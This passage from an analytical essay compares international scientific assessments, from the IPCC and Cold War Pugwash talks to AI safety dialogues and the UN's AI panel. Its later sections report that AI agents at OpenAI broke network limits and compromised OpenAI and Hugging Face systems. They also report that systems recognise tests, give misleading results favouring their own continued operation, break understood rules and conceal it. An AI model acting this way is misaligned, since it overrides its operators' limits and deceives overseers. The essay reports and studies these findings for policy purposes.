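The second Trump administration has gone much further. In February 2025, it prevented American officials from attending an IPCC meeting in Hangzhou, China. It also stopped funding the organisation and nominated no authors, according to E&E News' *The IPCC said humans cause climate change*. In January 2026, it announced that the United States would leave more than 60 international organisations, including the IPCC. The IPCC replied that all UN members were free to take part, "with or without a formal announcement", so a future administration could return easily.

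Some scientists based in the United States are still contributing. Inside Climate News' *What Top Climate Scientists Think of Trump's Treaty Withdrawals* quotes Daniele Visioni of Cornell University, who remains an author although he worries that the government might keep him out of the country. But scientists can't approve a summary on Washington's behalf. If the United States stays away, the next reports could have American authors and the Chinese government's approval without committing the American government to their findings. Bloomberg Law's *Major United Nations Report Faces Budget Woes Amid US Pull Back* (2026) found that the American absence had contributed to a budget shortfall and given Europe and China room for larger roles.

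### Delay by consensus

The IPCC's other members have spent nearly three years arguing about when to publish its next reports, which are supposed to inform the second "global stocktake", a review of progress under the Paris Agreement that ends in late 2028. At a meeting in Addis Ababa in October 2026, governments failed for the sixth time to agree on a timetable, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026). India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia have been among the strongest supporters of publishing at least some of the reports after the stocktake.

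Bomzan (2026), in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, lists the four remaining options for the timetable. The fastest would deliver all three main reports between May and September 2028, while the slowest would delay the last until July 2029. Supporters of a slower timetable point out that the IPCC chose its authors only in August 2025, which leaves less than three years for the work. That is a fair concern, especially for countries with few scientists. But a former IPCC author told Carbon Brief, in *Ongoing failure to agree AR7 timeline is unprecedented in IPCC history*, that some countries were using delay to play down climate science. Governments that favour delay may have different reasons for it.

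Even under the fastest option, only the report on climate science would be ready by the time the technical part of the stocktake ends in June 2028. The reports on the effects of climate change and on cutting emissions would arrive just before the final political meeting.

Governments now also disagree about what the minutes of their meetings should include. In March 2026, European governments wanted the minutes to show which country had said what, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–27 March 2026* (2026). Saudi Arabia objected to publishing even the number of countries on each side. India argued that such numbers did not matter in a body that works by consensus. The members could not agree and postponed approval of the minutes of three earlier meetings. Anonymous minutes may help governments compromise, but they make it harder for outsiders to see who is blocking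 an agreement.

On 4 December 2026, IPCC members agreed on a budget for 2027, which averted an immediate funding crisis, but they put off deciding the timetable until a meeting in Singapore in March (Carbon Brief, *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks*, 2026). The IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, had warned that all the reports could appear by the end of 2028 only if governments decided on the dates before the end of 2026, a deadline they have now effectively missed. In its announcement, the IPCC stressed that work would continue, but Robert Vautard, one of its leading scientists, called the announcement "misleading" because conditions were so difficult.

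### Is approval worth the trouble?

The case for approval is that governments find it awkward to disown findings they have approved. De Pryck considers approval one of the main reasons policymakers see the IPCC as legitimate, and notes that campaigners have used the summaries as evidence in court. Governments with strong reasons to resist the finding on human influence on the climate still approved each stronger version of it, which supports this view.

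The opposing view is that governments use approval to remove whatever might harm their interests. The deletions in Berlin are good evidence for this. EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text* also reports that Saudi Arabia kept a more recent summary from naming fossil fuels as the root cause of climate change. Delay may be even more damaging, because an accurate report is much less useful if it arrives after the decision it was meant to inform.

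Each view is right about a different kind of finding. Approval has worked well for measurements and explanations, but much less well for findings that compare countries or evaluate their policies. Researchers have therefore suggested giving more prominence to the technical summaries, which governments don't edit line by line, and moving the most political questions to separate bodies. The Group of Scientific Experts did something similar when it put national findings in appendices that didn't need everyone's agreement.

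Governments could also give up control of the timetable but keep control of the wording. The radiation committee avoids one part of the IPCC's problem because it is funded from the UN's regular budget, while the IPCC depends on voluntary contributions. The UN's AI panel has to report every year, and governments don't approve its reports line by line. Its members can therefore respond to new evidence much faster, but no government has agreed to any of the sentences they write.

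## Meetings of scientists outside government

Scientists who meet in private, in what diplomats call unofficial or Track II dialogue, have even more freedom than the UN's AI panel. They can discuss ideas their governments have rejected without committing anyone to anything. But they still have to persuade officials at home, who may not listen.

The best-known example concerns missile defence. In the 1960s, American scientists tried to convince Soviet scientists that systems for shooting down nuclear missiles would drive an arms race. In 1972 the two governments signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which strictly limited such systems. Scholars still disagree about how much the scientists contributed to the treaty.

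### Why a defence could be dangerous

Suppose country A thinks it can deter an attack only if 100 of its warheads would reach country B. If B builds a defence that A expects to stop 100 warheads, A will want 200. If the defence then works badly and stops only 20, B faces 180 warheads instead of 100. B may respond by building more interceptors or missiles, which continues the arms race. The argument assumes that adding a warhead costs less than stopping one, as Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, said publicly.

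Defences could also make a crisis more dangerous. A system that can't stop a full attack might still stop the few missiles that survive a surprise strike, which gives each side a reason to strike first. Rani points out in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile* that this reasoning would have been unfamiliar in Moscow, where the military still wanted to be able to strike first in a crisis.

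Scientists could work out how easily decoys would fool a radar, but they could not measure how a government would react to its rival's defences. Kubbig (1996), in *Communicators in the Cold War*, notes that the scientists used technical arguments in debates that were also about how the two countries wanted to live with each other.

### How the argument reached Moscow

The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs began in 1957, when Soviet and American scientists had almost no other way to discuss nuclear weapons with each other. At the conference in Udaipur, India, in January 1964, the American physicists Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann presented a paper on missile defence and the arms race. The Soviet Union was already building a missile defence system around Moscow. It officially held that defence was moral and offence immoral, according to the PIR Center (2024), a Russian research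 institute that has collected Soviet diplomats' recollections.

William Foster, the head of the American arms control agency, also made the argument to a Soviet diplomat over lunch, eleven days before the Udaipur conference opened. He told the diplomat that both countries could give up large defensive systems. He expected such a system to cost at least $15 billion to $20 billion. The Soviet government would therefore have heard the proposal even without Pugwash.

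But the scientists could keep arguing for years. Rani finds that the head of the Soviet Pugwash delegation was deeply sceptical in January 1964 but more sympathetic later that year, after informal meetings with Americans. Two American scientists who met him before and after credited those meetings with the change. Kubbig thinks smaller groups were more effective than the large conferences. The most important was a Soviet-American study group that grew out of a Pugwash conference in Moscow in 1960. Paul Doty, a Harvard biochemist, led its American side from 1962 until the group ended in 1975.

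Soviet leaders were harder to convince. In February 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, discussed missile defence with British ministers in London. According to the State Department's *British Discussions with the Soviets on ABMs* (1967), he said he "fully understood the view" that one side's defences encouraged the other to build more offensive weapons. He accepted this explanation, at least in conversation, but rejected the policy of limiting defences. He argued that nuclear war would become impossible if every country perfected its defences, and he accused the Americans of wanting to kill people "in the cheapest possible way".

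Kosygin had not changed his mind by June, when he met President Johnson. Johnson told him the United States wanted to discuss offensive as well as defensive weapons. Kosygin replied that he was "still shocked" by McNamara's speech comparing the costs of offence and defence, according to Read's *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State*, an American summary of the meeting.

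Doty's group met in Moscow that December. According to *U.S.-Soviet Discussions* (1967), the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' record of the meeting, Doty proposed that the group first seek an "agreed assessment" of what was driving the arms race and only then discuss how to control it. The Soviet scientists' proposed agenda already included ways of reducing missile defences and "keeping them thin".

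One Soviet participant, Alexander Shchukin, did not believe that missile defences had led the United States to put several warheads on each missile. George Rathjens replied that this was exactly what was happening, and that the Americans were perhaps overreacting. His answer was useful evidence because he was describing his own country's behaviour and admitting that it might be a mistake.

The Soviet scientists also wanted the Americans to discuss offensive and defensive weapons together. Vladimir Khvostov said he was pleased to hear them do so, which they had not done at Udaipur in 1964. Jerome Wiesner, a former White House science adviser, explained that the Americans had only begun to think through the effects of missile defence at that time. Both sides had therefore changed their thinking since Udaipur, although Western accounts usually describe the Americans teaching the Russians.

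### What changed the Soviet government's position

In 1972 the Soviet and American governments limited themselves to two missile defense sites each, and in 1974 they reduced this to one. According to Adler's *The emergence of cooperation*, the idea of limiting defenses came from American experts and reached the Soviet Union largely through official negotiations. Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* gives more credit to scientists who worked across borders, because they brought information and ideas into a closed society. The two accounts are compatible, but Adler's gives the American government a larger role in conveying the idea.

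There is good evidence that the American scientists persuaded some of their Soviet colleagues. Von Hippel names two senior physicists in *Arms Control Physics*, Lev Artsimovich and Mikhail Millionshchikov, who then helped win over their government. In a memo drafted for the leadership of the Soviet Academy of Sciences in September 1972, Millionshchikov attributed six agreements, including the ABM Treaty, to Pugwash proposals. He wrote that participants could "unofficially inform" the government bodies dealing with these problems. Evangelista (2023) quotes the memo from a Russian archive in *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War*. The memo is valuable because an insider wrote it within months of the treaty, but Millionshchikov had led the Soviet side in these talks and had an obvious reason to praise them.

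*Gorbachev's unofficial arms control advisers*, in Physics Today, describes a 1983 letter from another group of Soviet scientists to their American counterparts. The Soviet scientists recalled that American physicists' arguments against missile defence had helped convince senior Soviet physicists in the late 1960s. They were worried about President Reagan's missile defence plans, so they also had a reason to remind the Americans of those arguments.

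The Soviet scientists' influence on Soviet leaders is much less certain. The scientists had access to the party leader, Leonid Brezhnev, and to the premier, but Rani found very little evidence that they appealed to either directly. Soviet officials did follow the discussions, and some attended the December 1967 meeting. The leaders also took notice when a prominent Soviet scientist and a Soviet military official disagreed over missile defence at a conference that year.

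Sceptics point to cost and parity. By the early 1970s the Soviet Union had roughly caught up with the United States in long-range missiles, and a treaty could protect that equality. Adler himself lists other Soviet motives, including fear of America's technological lead, a desire for better relations with the West and the hope of spending the savings on civilian industry. Rani thinks it about equally likely that Soviet advisers had all concluded that missile defence would not work. If so, the leaders gave up very little and might have signed regardless of what the scientists said.

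American leaders had several motives too. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that the treaty's supporters used it to pursue disarmament, stability and national advantage at the same time. According to the National Security Archive's *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972*, the Nixon administration valued it as a check on Soviet missiles. Henry Kissinger told Congress in June 1972 that limits on defence reduced the incentive to deploy more offensive weapons. He had heard Doty and Wiesner make the same case in Moscow in 1967 as a member of the American delegation.

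Kosygin's remarks in London support the sceptics' view. If he already understood the argument in early 1967 and still opposed limits, something besides the argument must have changed before 1972. But cost and parity don't fully explain why the Soviet government agreed to limit weapons it had called moral. The scientists probably made it easier for leaders to accept an agreement they increasingly wanted for other reasons.

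The argument may also have been partly wrong. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002, but the Soviet nuclear stockpile kept growing quickly after 1972. Rani doubts that it would have grown much faster without the treaty. Agreement between rivals may improve their relations even if the explanation they agree on exaggerates one cause.

### When the roles were reversed

In the 1980s, Soviet scientists tried to persuade Washington that Reagan's planned space-based defences would be futile. They published calculations showing that much cheaper countermeasures could defeat such a system. Von Hippel, who worked closely with them, judged their direct effect on the American debate "negligible". They had more success at home, where they helped persuade Mikhail Gorbachev not to build a similar system. The same network arranged the private seismic stations of 1986.

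Evangelista suggests why the argument reached leaders more easily in Moscow than in Washington. Soviet leaders respected prominent scientists and gave them privileged access, so a few well-placed physicists could have more influence there than in the United States, where scientists had to compete with many other groups for their government's attention. He leaves open whether Chinese scientists have similar access to their leaders. He also notes that contacts between China and the United States are much more common than Soviet-American contacts were, so a meeting of scientists is less special.

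### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Western and Chinese scientists began the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in 2023. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell from the West and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin from China have been among the leading figures. Four meetings have each produced a statement:

| Meeting | Main factual claim | Main recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford, 2023 | Uncontrolled development of frontier AI could threaten humanity | Coordinated global action on safety research and governance |
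| Beijing, March 2024 | Unsafe AI may pose catastrophic or even existential risks | Red lines against AI that copies or improves itself, seeks power, deceives its creators, or helps with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks |
| Venice, September 2024 | Science cannot yet ensure control of very advanced AI | Safety institutes, emergency plans, proof of safety from developers, research on verification |
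| Shanghai, July 2025 | Some AI systems already show signs of undermining human control | Safety assurances from developers and red lines that others can verify |

The Venice proposals were the most detailed. According to Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, developers would have to show their national authorities that their systems would not cross the Beijing red lines. Countries could refuse market access to those that did not comply with global standards, and an international body would help coordinate. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) also called for independent audits.

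Chinese and Western signatories therefore agreed on more than a general warning. They included Yao and Geoffrey Hinton, who both attended the Shanghai meeting and have won the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize. But the statements have the same weakness as the international agricultural assessment, because they combine facts with calls for demanding policies. They also don't estimate how likely the dangers are.

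It is hard to show that the dialogues have changed any government's policy. The Venice scientists called for incident reporting, and two years later Washington and Beijing announced an incident channel. That may be a coincidence, because many others had proposed something similar and several serious incidents had occurred in the meantime. Historians of the ABM Treaty have Millionshchikov's memo, but comparable papers from Beijing or Washington may not appear for decades.

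IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists the Shanghai meeting last. In 2026, Bengio, Russell, Yao and Zhang served on the steering committee of a different project, in Singapore.

### The Singapore Consensus

Singapore's government organised scientific exchanges on AI safety in April 2025 and May 2026, and each led to a list of research priorities. For the 2026 list, the writers collected proposals from the International AI Safety Report (a research review led by Bengio) and other recent lists. They sent a draft to the steering committee and all participants, then revised it several times after written comments and in-person discussions. They aimed to record points of "broad consensus". Their account of the process mentions no vote or procedure for recording dissent, so readers can't tell which priorities were controversial.

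Five of the 14 steering committee members work at Chinese institutions and four at American ones. Contributors to the 2026 edition included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, as well as Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei and Ant Group. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under China's industry ministry, also took part. The list of contributors includes no American government agency, no Russian institution and nobody from DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI developers.

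The 2025 edition covered ways to assess risks, build safer systems and control them after release. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* added society's ability to withstand failures and misuse, because prevention had not stopped a growing number of incidents. Its contributors also wrote a companion report on AI agents, with ten principles such as giving an agent only the access it needs and making sure people can interrupt it. The 2026 consensus leaves out policy research, and it supports sharing safety research except for sensitive intellectual property. These limits probably made agreement easier, but they also exclude much of what governments and companies disagree about.

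### Agreeing on research without agreeing on the danger

People who disagree about a risk can still agree to study it. Suppose one scientist thinks a new model would barely help someone build a biological weapon, and another thinks it would help a great deal. Both should want an uplift study, which measures how much more people can do with the model than without it. The Singapore Consensus recommends such studies but doesn't set a limit on risk, and it lists "practical thresholds for unacceptable levels of risk" as something researchers still need to develop.

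The same gap exists for the red lines, which the Beijing scientists recommended in 2024. Two years later, the Singapore contributors still listed defining "clear, operationalizable red lines" for loss of control as a research task. Without a precise definition, two laboratories could test the same model and disagree about whether it had crossed a red line.

The 2026 edition makes some strong claims about risk. The contributors write that a major biological attack using AI "may be possible within months or years". Their evidence is that several developers can no longer rule out a high risk of misuse, and that others are about to publish the weights of similarly capable models. But not being able to rule out a danger does not show that it exists. The contributors also give no probability, and "months or years" covers very different degrees of urgency.

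### Are the participants free to disagree?

The main objection to all these meetings is that the participants are not a representative sample. Organisers tend to invite people who already worry about the problem, and those who don't may see no reason to come. The strategist Herman Kahn made a similar complaint about the missile defence debate, saying it was one-sided because about 90% of the American scientists who usually spoke publicly on defence opposed missile defence. The American scientists who went to Moscow could report what their colleagues thought, but they did not represent everyone who advised the Pentagon.

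Governments may also limit what participants can say. The Soviet government chose who could attend Pugwash and at first hoped to use the conferences for propaganda. Andrei Sakharov, the Soviet physicist and dissident, later complained that its delegates behaved like disciplined officials rather than independent scientists. In December 1967, Millionshchikov said he couldn't imagine an arms agreement while the Vietnam War continued, but his government signed two in 1972, with the war still going on. He may have been repeating an official position, or he may have sincerely misjudged his leaders.

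Outsiders learn more from what participants concede, especially if it is awkward for their own side. Chinese companies publish the weights of many of the most capable open models. Yet the Singapore contributors, including Alibaba staff, describe the safeguards on such models as relatively easy to remove and call misuse of the models a shared international problem. American companies would also find parts of the text uncomfortable. The contributors warn that developers increasingly use AI to oversee other AI, so people may struggle to check the oversight. The contributors also want independent testers to have secure access to models.

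These concessions suggest that the participants were not simply repeating national positions. But the concessions required little of them, because everyone contributed in a personal capacity and no company promised to do anything. The text also contains no recommendation that developers stop publishing powerful models. Chinese companies would have had much more to lose from one, and because the text left out policy, nobody had to accept or refuse it.

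### Private talks between Americans and Chinese

Other unofficial dialogues get less publicity. Scott Singer, who works on American-Chinese relations at the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, convenes some of them, according to his biography in Singer and Munga (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Because such talks are private, participants may speak more frankly, but outsiders can't judge whether anyone changed their mind.

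At the Brookings Institution in October 2026, American experts discussed what these exchanges could achieve, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment favoured technical exchanges on loss of control and on models that behave differently when they recognise a test. Both are also Singapore priorities. James Lewis, who has negotiated with China, did not think AI was ready for arms control, because the two countries see the risks differently and lack the necessary data. His view is a useful check on the scientists' statements, which could make the governments seem closer than they are.

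Kyle Chan of Brookings stressed that Beijing's top leaders had to approve the engagement. China Daily is owned by the Chinese state and has an interest in that message, but the history of Pugwash supports his point. Soviet scientists could explore new ideas with the Americans only because their government let them attend, and its officials were listening. If Beijing or Washington stopped scientists from travelling or sharing results, the private meetings would lose much of their value even if the participants still agreed.

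## The two international scientific reports on AI

Two groups of experts now write regular reports on AI for the world's governments. One produces the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of Britain's AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and reached its second edition in February 2026. The other is the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members published their first report in July 2026. Unlike the IPCC, neither group needs governments to approve its wording.

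The groups overlap. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who has also helped lead the meetings of Western and Chinese scientists, chairs the first and co-chairs the second. Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir sit on the UN panel and advised on the 2026 safety report. Balaraman Ravindran, another UN panel member, was India's nominee to the safety report's advisory panel in 2025. Agreement between the two groups is therefore weaker confirmation of a conclusion than agreement between groups with no members in common would be.

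### A chair with the last word

The UK government commissioned Bengio to lead the safety report. It has agreed to provide the report's secretariat until the participating countries settle on a long-term international home for it (UK government, 2025).

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) includes the rules for the first edition. Under these rules, Bengio had the final decision on the report's scope, writers and wording. Each country at the Bletchley summit could nominate one person to an advisory panel, which commented on drafts and had to meet at least twice for each report.

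When panel members disagreed, Bengio and the secretariat first looked for wording that everyone could accept. If they found none, he decided. Panel members then saw a near-final version, and anyone who still objected could have their own view printed in a footnote or an appendix. This rule allows for objections such as Ireland's complaint about the negative tone of the 2024 report. A country's nominee could not delete a sentence or delay publication.

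The UK government said the IPCC's practice helped inspire these principles, but the principles leave out the IPCC's most distinctive step, approval by governments. Skipping it saves a great deal of time. Bengio's team published an interim version of the report in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025, then two updates, and the second edition in February 2026.

The drawback is that the report commits no government to anything. In the second edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) state that the advisory panel "provided technical feedback only" and that the writers had full discretion over the content. According to their disclaimer, the text does not necessarily represent the views of any government that supported it, or of Bengio himself. A government that backs the report does little more than nominate an adviser and lend its name. The closest thing to an obligation is in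 the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*, a July 2025 list of panel members, which states that the members will promote the findings in their own countries.

Governments chose people with quite different backgrounds for this role. The United States sent a lawyer from its Commerce Department, Britain sent a departmental chief scientific adviser, and China sent Yi Zeng, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Ukraine had a nominee but Russia did not.

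### China stays and the United States steps back

China again nominated a representative for the 2026 edition. The senior advisers included Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, who have both taken part in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, and the writing group included Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation in Beijing. The 18 firms that reviewed the draft included American, Korean, Emirati and Saudi companies but none from China.

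The US Commerce Department's name appeared on the 2025 edition, and one of its officials was still listed on the advisory panel that July. American officials commented on drafts of the 2026 edition, but Bengio confirmed that the United States declined to sign the final version. Outside government, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI reviewed the draft, and several of the writers work at American universities.

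The Commerce Department did not explain the decision. American officials may have disliked the content, or the administration may have been avoiding international commitments. The second explanation seems more likely, because in January 2026 the administration also left the World Health Organization and announced that it would leave the IPCC. But American officials did comment on the drafts, which suggests they had not lost all interest.

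The American government's refusal to sign the report did little harm to the science, since the companies that hold most of the relevant facts still took part. But it weakened the report as a shared assessment. Chinese officials can now point out that their government supported the report and the American government did not, even though most of the report's evidence concerns American models.

The 2026 edition is also narrower than its predecessor. It covers only "emerging risks", those that arise from the most capable general-purpose models, and drops bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. Bengio and colleagues left these subjects to others, including the UN panel. A narrow scope allows more depth, but many countries have other priorities. In a foreword to the edition, India's minister for information technology linked AI safety to fair access to computing power and data.

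### How the UN chose its experts

The UN General Assembly created the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for governments, in a resolution it adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025. The United States could have demanded a vote, as it did at the same meeting on an unrelated text about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states, according to the UN's account of the session.

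Governments had argued over how much influence they should have over the UN's AI panel. Tony Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes the dispute in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. His side wanted governments to give the panel some guidance and have more say in nominating experts. Richer countries opposed any way for governments to influence it. The two sides agreed more easily that the panel should be independent of large technology companies. Because they could not settle on detailed rules, they adopted a vague resolution that did not explain how the panel would set its procedures.

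An open call in September and October 2025 drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries. According to the UN's *FAQ*, the selection took account of expertise, discipline, region, gender and government nominations, and no country could have more than two members. The Secretary-General then proposed a single list of 40 names, including two Americans (Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer), two Chinese members (Song Haitao and Wang Jian) and one Russian (Andrei Neznamov). Russia has an expert on this panel, although it had no nominee for the safety report.

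In February 2026 the United States asked for a recorded vote on the list, according to the UN's account of the meeting. The Assembly appointed the 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The other 72 member states did not vote.

The American representative called the panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The panel had not yet made any scientific findings for her to dispute. She also warned the UN against trying to regulate AI, which the panel has no power to do. Her concern about regulation is easier to understand for the Global Dialogue, where governments discuss policy and the panel must present its reports.

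Ukraine supported the panel but had "serious reservations" about the Russian member. Its representative said the member had close links with Russian institutions, including a management role at a leading state-owned bank. Because the Assembly voted on the whole list, Ukraine could not object to one person without withholding support from the other 39. The same question about outside ties applies to other members, and Oweke counts four whose main jobs are at large American technology companies.

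China's representative wanted the panel to treat capacity-building, which means helping countries gain the skills and equipment to use and assess AI, as a "core issue". The negotiators had not settled how the panel's members would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreements. Britain's representative asked the members to agree on these procedures and publish them.

| | International AI Safety Report, 2026 | UN scientific panel |
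|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the experts | Bengio appoints writers and governments nominate advisers | The Secretary-General proposes members and the General Assembly appoints them |
| Who decides the wording | The writers, led by Bengio | The 40 members |
| How readers learn of dissent | Footnotes or an appendix, under the 2024 rules | A general statement that members need not endorse every point |
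| United States | Companies and academics took part, but the government did not sign | Two members, but the government voted against the appointments |
| China | A government nominee, two senior advisers and a writer | Two members |
| Russia | No nominee | One member |
| Scope | Emerging risks from general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI |

### What the forty members agreed on

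The panel first met on 3 March 2026 and released its preliminary report on 1 July. Its other co-chair is Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner. According to the UN's transcript of the launch, she said the members had written the text together in about a month and a half. She described it as "the minimum we all agree on".

The report's disclaimer describes the content only as a "broad consensus" among the members and adds that none of them has to endorse every point. Members can broadly agree on a report even if they unanimously support few of its findings. Suppose the report contained 100 findings and each of the 40 members rejected two, with no two members rejecting the same one. Every member would agree with 98% of the findings, but only 20 findings would have everyone's support.

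Readers can't tell which findings these are. The panel did not attach names to objections, so officials in Beijing and Washington cannot check whether the other country's members accepted a particular sentence. The safety report's footnotes are more useful for this, even though its advisers have less power over the text.

Ressa also said that differences between nations had not been the hardest part, because scientists from every region had looked at the same evidence and reached the same conclusions. That would be an encouraging contrast with 1959, when each scientist's view of the disputed seismic evidence matched his nationality. But Ressa was presenting her own panel's work, and the members have published no record of their discussions that would let others check her account.

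On loss of control, the United Nations panel found no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions, and growing evidence that they sometimes don't. It also found that leading systems are getting better at recognising tests and can produce misleading results that favour their own continued operation. Bengio said at the launch that progress might level off, continue at its present pace or speed up as AI does more of the research on AI. He said he was agnostic about which would happen. The members therefore agreed on what researchers have observed and on several possible futures, but not on how likely a disaster is.

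They acknowledged that gaps in their evidence kept them from drawing confident conclusions about jobs, the wider economy or the environment. Ressa said that forecasts of AI's economic effects differ by a factor of ten. Bengio noted that studies of employment take a year or two, so they describe the effects of older models. Even the July report only included figures up to May. Companies have no common standard for reporting energy and water use, so their figures cannot be compared. The panel uses the term "evidence dilemma" for the general problem that governments may have to act before the evidence is clear.

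The General Assembly also deliberately limited the panel to non-military uses of AI. This probably made it easier for rivals to accept experts from each other's countries, but it excludes much of what they fear most. The UN's radiation committee had no such restriction in the 1950s and could estimate the fallout from American and Soviet bombs. The AI panel can study a model that finds weaknesses in a bank's software, but not what happens when an army uses the same model against an enemy. Governments discuss autonomous weapons in separate talks, with no such scientific body to inform them.

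### What governments took from the report

The first Global Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, less than a week after the report came out. Bengio said the panel would supply facts, while governments at the Dialogue would look for common ground on policy. He thought mixing the two roles distorts the facts, and gave the political wrangling over the IPCC's summaries as an example. Ressa said the lack of recommendations made the report "usable in Washington and Beijing and Manila".

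Governments mostly wanted to discuss access to AI. Bengio recalled that when the co-chairs met UN members in New York on 19 June, many of the questions were about the gap between rich and poor countries, the concentration of power and national sovereignty. In Geneva, speakers from governments, companies and universities called for a narrower digital divide, more technical cooperation and protection of human rights, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked for a global mechanism to ensure that everyone benefits from AI.

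Song Haitao, one of the panel's Chinese members, presented its work on governance and reliability. Xinhua's Chinese-language report on the meeting quotes him as saying that unequal access to computing infrastructure and frontier models leaves developing countries short of the skills to evaluate AI, audit its safety and set standards. That is close to what the panel had written. He added that China was systematically helping these countries through the UN, and that open-source AI offered them a path suited to local needs.

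Song sits on the panel in a personal capacity, but both additions support Chinese policy. China had asked in February for capacity-building to come first, and its companies publish many of the leading open models. Xinhua is a state news agency and may have picked the remarks that suited Beijing, so its account does not prove that Song was speaking for his government. Still, a country can accept a report as a whole and quote mainly the parts that help it. The panel's finding that developers have almost no way to limit the misuse of open models would have been less convenient for China.

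Some participants wanted more agreement on evidence. At a session on making countries' rules work together, a co-chair said that the world had enough principles for AI but needed "a common way to prove they're being implemented", according to the UN's transcript. A scientific report can't provide that on its own, because someone has to check whether the principles are being implemented.

### The breach of Hugging Face

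Between May and July 2026, AI agents being trained and tested at OpenAI broke through the limits on their network access and compromised parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models. No human directed the individual steps. On 21 September, the panel published an unedited version of its brief on the incident so that world leaders would have it for their annual meeting in New York.

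*AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, says the panel relied on disclosures by the two companies, an investigation by METR (an American organisation that tests AI models) and wider research. The panel did not conduct its own investigation of the breach. According to Oweke, the panel's thematic briefs also receive less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports.

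Bengio said that the incident combined three conditions that researchers had long warned about: the agents had a misaligned goal (one that conflicted with what people intended), they were capable of pursuing it, and their environment let them. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI drew two lessons in its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026). The immediate lesson is that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. The panel is more worried by the other lesson, that agents trained the way developers train them today may pursue aims nobody gave them, break safety rules they understand and conceal it afterwards.

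The panel defines loss of control as the point at which people can no longer rely on being able to steer or stop an AI system. People did stop these agents, but the panel notes that this doesn't guarantee they could stop more capable ones. The panel doesn't estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when it might happen, but it refuses to treat that uncertainty as a sign of safety. This is sensible, because one incident that ended can't show how often others would end.

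The panel describes, rather than recommends, practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity that governments could consider, such as incident reporting and independent scrutiny. It also points out that failures can cross borders and that no company or country sees enough incidents to recognise every pattern. A government that kept its incidents secret would make it harder for everyone, including itself, to learn from them.

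*Traditional safeguards for AI agents are unraveling* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, relayed the panel's main conclusions without dispute. This was a weak test of China's willingness to accept the panel's findings, because the incident embarrassed an American company and Beijing lost nothing by acknowledging it. The response to a similar brief about a Chinese developer would reveal more. The evidence was also almost entirely American, much like the seismic records that Soviet scientists had to judge in 1959.

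### At the Security Council

Two days after the brief appeared, France chaired a UN Security Council meeting on AI and international security. It was the Council's first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). On the same day, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics.

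Xinhua's Chinese-language summary of the meeting gives the positions of five governments:

| Country | Position |
|---|---|
| France | AI should advance only as fast as people's ability to understand, evaluate and control it, under common rules made at the UN |
| China | Countries should unite and give equal weight to development and security |
| Britain | Governments must ensure safe AI and open companies, and prepare better for accidents |
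| United States | The speed of frontier development is no reason to pause it |
| Russia | Human control comes first, but each state should decide on the controls for itself, and dialogue must be between governments |

These positions differ over who should respond to the breach and how, but none contradicts the panel's account of it. That silence is weak evidence of agreement, since diplomats may not have wanted to argue about technical details in public. But the American objection was again about the UN's role. According to the Center on International Cooperation, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that international discussion "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

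Bengio asked the Council for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared system for reporting one, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also wanted fast and accurate ways to report and classify incidents. Their shared request means more than general support for safety would, because Bengio is a critic of current training methods and Altman heads the company responsible for the breach. A common reporting system would expose OpenAI's future failures, though it would also expose those of its competitors.

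That week, leaders and ministers mentioned AI in 128 of 194 speeches at the General Assembly. Only five delegations had done so four years earlier. The brief accounts for little of this increase, because the breach was already public and other incidents had followed it.

### Faulty models or careless companies

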